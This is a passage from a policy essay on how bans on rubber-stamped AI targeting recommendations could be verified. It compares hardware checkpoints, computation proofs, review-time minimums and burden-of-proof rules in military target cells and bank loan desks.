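Harack and colleagues note that this kind of logging needs no speculative technology. They see the main obstacle as political, because human examiners of the opened records would learn about army equipment and operations that have nothing to do with the treaty. A long delay before opening the records would make them less sensitive, but rivals might not trust a system that let a state wait years to show it had complied.

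### Inspecting only the trigger

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to make inspections of the weapon itself less intrusive. Inspectors would see only the parts that control the use of force, which he calls "verification zones". The rest of the drone would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. A small program between the two, the checkpoint, would control which instructions reach the verification zones. If it accepts orders to fire only from the operator's channel, the AI on board can't fire the weapon.

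A checkpoint is short enough for an inspector to understand, and a fingerprint of its code would later show whether anyone had changed it. But fixing a harmless bug changes the fingerprint as completely as removing the human does, so the inspectors would have to return. CNAS worries about a similar problem with devices that monitor software continuously. An innocent update just before a conflict could trigger an alert and convince other states that the army was cheating.

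Mittelsteadt also suggests ways to detect AI or changes to code without reading the code. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips, although ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones. Inspectors could also attach a sensor that learns a running computer's faint radio emissions and reports unfamiliar patterns. Researchers funded by the US military detected malicious software this way more than 99 per cent of the time, but worn circuits and nearby radar jamming can also change the emissions.

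Even a perfect checkpoint would not verify human judgment. Mittelsteadt describes a version that lets an AI send target coordinates to the weapon but blocks it from sending the order to fire. The hardware thus enforces partial automation, in which the software picks the target and a person approves it. An inspector can verify that the order came through the operator's channel, but not that the operator thought about it. Harack and colleagues point out that a remote computer could send the order instead of a person. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips could let states prove that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense", but an operator who approves everything would meet that standard.

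CNAS also considers restricting weapons and behavior that rivals can observe from outside. States could ban all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. They could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. Neither approach would cover software that recommends targets to staff at a headquarters.

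### Proving what a computer did

Much of the verification research from 2025 and 2026 deals with data centres instead of weapons. The most capable AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. To check location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. There is no similar physical check on what the chip's owner does with its output.

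Harack and colleagues describe how a state could prove what a model had computed without publishing it. The data centre commits to a fingerprint of each input and output as the model runs. A rival then picks a random sample, and a facility that both sides guard reruns the model with the same inputs and settings. If the state has told the truth, the outputs match. The rival learns only whether the sample passed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking the fingerprints on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that they cover all the data entering and leaving the building.

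These methods don't exist yet at the necessary scale. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

Even if the methods work, a rival would learn no more from them about an attack than a supplier could learn from a complete log of prompts and answers. The officer decides after the computation has ended, so a proof about the computation cannot include that decision. Harack and colleagues likewise note that the same search for software security flaws may be legitimate work for a defender and misuse by a criminal.

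Targeting software, like a credit model, may be too small for these checks to cover. Baker covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and a model that recognises vehicles in photographs can run on either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but that visits take a lot of labour and don't allow continuous monitoring.

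A state could instead screen its own systems for forbidden uses, as many AI companies already do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers this for a ban on certain AI research. It expects that adding another forbidden use to the screening would be easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything would be very hard. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if states don't trust the monitoring, they may have to reveal everything their chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off while inspectors from rival states watch. Switching the chips off would stop them from choosing targets, but it would also stop all their permitted work.

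People can supply some of the information that hardware misses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that whistleblowers and interviews can test loosely defined commitments, while technical methods often verify only narrow claims. For example, an officer could say that approvals were a formality, which no chip can detect. But Baker warns that such methods depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. An officer who describes how targets are approved may also reveal how the army finds them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, this problem affects AI verification generally, because each added assurance may expose valuable information, while hiding that information leaves doubts.

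### Does an unverifiable ban penalise the honest?

Critics of unverifiable bans argue that dishonest states gain an advantage over the honest ones that comply. Ten officers who spend ten minutes on each target can review 60 targets an hour, while ten who spend 20 seconds on each can approve 1,800. If speed decides the war, complying with the ban puts the careful army at a disadvantage.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports this worry. It banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. As David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a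 military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

It is less clear that the treaty itself put honest states at a disadvantage. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the West, although having trusted it could have been disastrous in a war. The lack of inspections also hurt honest states, because many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the Americans had no good way to show that they weren't.

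Other bans have shaped conduct without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann list bans that states regularly respect, including those on expanding "dumdum" bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. CNAS attributes much wartime restraint to fear of retaliation. For example, Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with gas of its own.

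These cases are weak evidence for a ban on machine targeting. CNAS acknowledges that many successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. Armies, however, value fast targeting highly. Fear of retaliation also deters a breach only if the enemy can detect it. Doctors can recognise injuries from gas or blinding lasers, but injuries from a strike do not show whether a human rubber-stamped the AI's advice.

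Cheating may be less advantageous than the critics assume. If the software is wrong one time in ten, the army that approves 1,800 targets an hour approves up to 180 mistakes. It wastes missiles, kills people who posed no threat and may make new enemies. An army that reviews its targets properly avoids some of this harm even if its rival doesn't review its own. Reviewing targets carefully is most dangerous when there is no time for it, as when a missile is about to hit a ship. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt strictly defensive systems in such cases, under human supervision.

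How much a state risks by trusting others also depends on how long they could cheat unnoticed. Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that verification should reveal any militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. Gubrud and Altmann expect fully autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing, so a secret programme to build them might be discovered in time. But a commander can order officers to rubber-stamp an AI's advice in the middle of a war, without any further development or testing. A treaty organisation that opens sealed records after a disputed strike would probably learn of this too late to affect the fighting. The records could still help the victims establish what happened and deter officers who expect to be held accountable later.

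## Would differently written bans be easier to verify?

Most rules on partial automation allow a machine to recommend a decision as long as a person reviews it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this condition can itself do harm. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input without defining what that means.

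Green found little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release.

Requiring human oversight also gives an agency an excuse to adopt poor software. The agency can say that a person will catch the mistakes, and blame that person when one gets through. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

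Green's clearest example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. The court's reasoning also depends on what the judge would have done without the score, which an inspector can't observe.

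### Proof before use

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide alone. In the mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

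The agency would also have to test the human oversight, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

An inspector could check a rule requiring an approved report more easily than a duty of meaningful review, because using the software without the report would itself be a breach. But the report would describe how people behaved in a test, and it could be out of date after the next software update or once staff became bored. The plan also assumes that the public can read the report, so it would suit a welfare office much better than a secret targeting unit.

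Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline overrode many of their software's errors and that better design might help other reviewers. But Green doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the staff to check its predictions.

Zhang (2025) cites Green in *Nirvana AI Governance* and argues that the unreliability of AI justifies human oversight only if someone also shows that involving a human gives better results. That supports Green's demand for evidence but also exposes a weakness in the plan. In the mixed cases, Green's default is a person working alone, and nobody has to prove that this person makes fewer mistakes than the software. A fairer test would compare the person alone, the software alone and the two together.

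### Banning the recommendation

If reviewers can't resist a recommendation, lawmakers could forbid the software from making one. An inspector would then check what the officer's screen displays, without needing to know what the officer was thinking.

Guyot and Moyes (2026) propose this for war in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36. They call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions".

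A bank could obey such a ban and change very little. It could delete the word "refuse" from the screen and show an applicant's 14 per cent risk beside the 12 per cent limit. If the ban also covered scores, the bank could put the riskiest applicants at the bottom of the queue. To prevent all such workarounds, the ban would have to cover nearly everything the model produces, including output that helps officers notice mistakes. An army would face similar disputes over software that flags a vehicle in a video without calling it a target.

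The rules that would replace these temporary halts are harder to verify. Article 36 wants to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, so an inspector would have to weigh the AI's output against everything else the officer knew. Human Rights Watch wants states to ensure, before they lift its moratorium, that such decisions are not "de facto automated", but an inspector could establish this only by detecting rubber-stamping. Both groups also want states to disclose how they use AI in targeting, so that outsiders would at least know which systems to ask about.

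A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An inspector could look for that source in the file and check its date and origin.

However, the source only has to be one "not generated exclusively by AI", according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). An AI summary edited by an analyst might therefore qualify, as might an old database entry typed by a person. A second source also helps only if commanders heed it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that, before the strike on the Iranian girls' school, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was outdated.

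### Cutting the connection

Lawmakers could instead allow the recommendation but forbid any technical connection between it and the action. An inspector would trace the links and send a test signal, much as proposed for nuclear firebreaks. A June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Under this rule, the person might have to read the coordinates to a separate crew, who would enter them by hand.

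Requiring an officer to type in each target by hand would slow attacks down and introduce new mistakes, since one mistyped digit can move a strike by several kilometres. It would prevent the software from attacking by itself, but the officer could still pass on every target unchecked. The rule would achieve even less at a loan desk, because Novak would type "refuse" instead of clicking on it.

### Minimum times and maximum caseloads

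Just Security finds that the military AI bills before Congress in mid-2026 did not address the pace of operations. In a June 2026 letter quoted by ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the signatories asked that whoever approves a target have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Human Rights Watch wants armies to limit the speed and scale of their systems to what users can mentally handle. An inspector would need a numerical minimum, such as 30 minutes per target, to enforce either demand.

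Such a minimum might burden armies less than they fear. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days of the war with Iran, according to Just Security. That is 425 a day, which 27 people working eight-hour shifts could review at 30 minutes each. The delay would matter much more for a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes. Lawmakers would probably exempt urgent targets, which would give armies a reason to call more targets urgent. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses to speed up its attacks cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse poor precautions.

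A minimum time would not catch Novak, who already keeps each file open for six minutes. But it would reduce the bank's incentive to tolerate rubber-stamping, because the bank would have to pay for six minutes per file whether or not officers read it. A maximum number of files per shift would work better than a minimum time for each one, because an officer could spend two minutes on a simple application and 20 on a difficult one.

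### Presuming that the machine decided

Colorado's draft rules and Germany's Federal Court of Justice already presume that software influenced some decisions. A stricter law could presume that the machine made any decision that matched its advice, unless the operator proved otherwise. An inspector would then need only a list of recommendations and a list of results.

How well this worked would depend on what the law accepted as proof. If a signature and a training certificate were enough, the bank could produce both for Novak. If the bank had to show that its officers caught at least 60 per cent of planted errors, or that they had recorded a judgement before seeing the advice, it would have to create evidence that most banks don't have today. This would burden careful lenders too, because Meyer's work would count as the machine's until the bank had paid for the tests. Novak could escape the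 presumption by rejecting files at random, but only in a few cases.

Green would also reverse the burden of proof, but earlier, by requiring an agency to show that its oversight works before it uses the software. This takes less work than defending individual decisions. But a presumption applied to individual decisions covers what officers do after the software arrives, so a lawmaker might reasonably want both.

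An army could rebut the presumption only by disclosing its targeting files. If it refused, a domestic court might rule against it, but a rival state would learn nothing new.

### Judging the results

A rule could also limit wrong decisions regardless of who makes them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act contains such a rule, according to Just Security. The bill would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but the defence secretary could waive the prohibition in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than trained human operators. An inspector could test that condition by giving the system and the operators the same cases. But a waiver would let the weapon attack without that judgement, so a rule about results replaces the ban instead of making it easier to verify.

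The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill keeps the prohibition and drops the waiver. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urges Congress to include robust guardrails in that bill, so that the Pentagon protects safety, ethics and its legal obligations. Those aims are compatible with any of these designs, so the clauses would determine what an inspector could check. For example, the Senate text defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as a commander's ability to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force. An inspector can test whether a commander has that ability, but a commander who never uses it would still comply.

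### The same rules in a bank and a target cell

A regulator can judge a bank's results fairly easily. Suppose the law allows no more than 2 per cent of loan refusals to be wrong. The regulator picks 400 refusals at random, has independent officers re-examine them, and finds 14 that the bank should have approved. That is 3.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.1 to 5.8 per cent, so the bank has very probably exceeded the limit. The bank can still offer the 14 applicants their loans.

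The same rule would largely fail for a cell of officers who approve targets. Counting the mistakes requires finding out who the dead were, but the army may control the site and the intelligence. The army also can't reverse a strike, so a limit on errors would take effect only after people had died.

Another rule that suits a bank would require officers to judge each application before they see the model's score. Green considers this kind of prompt promising. Applications arrive whether or not the bank has a model, so officers always have something to judge first.

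In a target cell, a site often reaches the officer only because the software nominated it, so an officer who records a judgement before seeing the software's advice already knows what that advice is. The army could avoid this by mixing 60 nominated sites with 60 similar ones that the software had not nominated, without telling the officer which were which. An officer who called 48 of the nominated sites and six of the others military would probably be using the evidence, while one who approved nearly all 120 probably would not. This would double the work, and the army would have to make sure that nobody attacked one of the added sites by mistake.

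### When the machine is more accurate

Some of these rules would lead to deaths or financial losses if the model's advice is better than the judgement of the person receiving it. If, on 10,000 loan applications, officers working alone made 1,000 mistakes, officers with advice made 800, and the model alone made 600, banning the recommendation would cause 200 more mistakes than allowing it. Recording a judgement first, or cutting the technical connection, would keep the advice available and mainly take extra time. Lawmakers who expect the model to be more accurate than the staff therefore have a reason to prefer those designs, even though a ban on recommendations may be simpler to inspect.

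But accuracy can change with the conditions. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now, but they show why a regulator should check how a system performs in unfamiliar conditions before relaxing a rule based on its average error rate.

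Some people would accept more mistakes to keep a decision human. Senator Slotkin's office, in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that militaries must reserve some decisions for people "regardless of the merits" of AI. No accuracy test can refute that view. It is easiest to defend for nuclear launch, where there is no error rate to measure. But Slotkin's own bill makes an exception to the principle, because its waiver would allow autonomous weapons in an emergency if their error rate were low enough.

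Green argues for keeping people involved because many decisions require more than a prediction. A judge has to balance the risk of another offence against other aims of a sentence, and a better risk score doesn't determine the right balance. Routine lending is closer to pure prediction, so it might pass Green's test for automation if the model proved trustworthy. A bank could then automate refusals openly, where the law allows it, and have Meyer and Novak hear appeals instead of signing every file. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, so the officers would also need to re-examine some refusals that nobody had challenged. A target cell could not use this arrangement, because the people it attacks have no chance to appeal beforehand.
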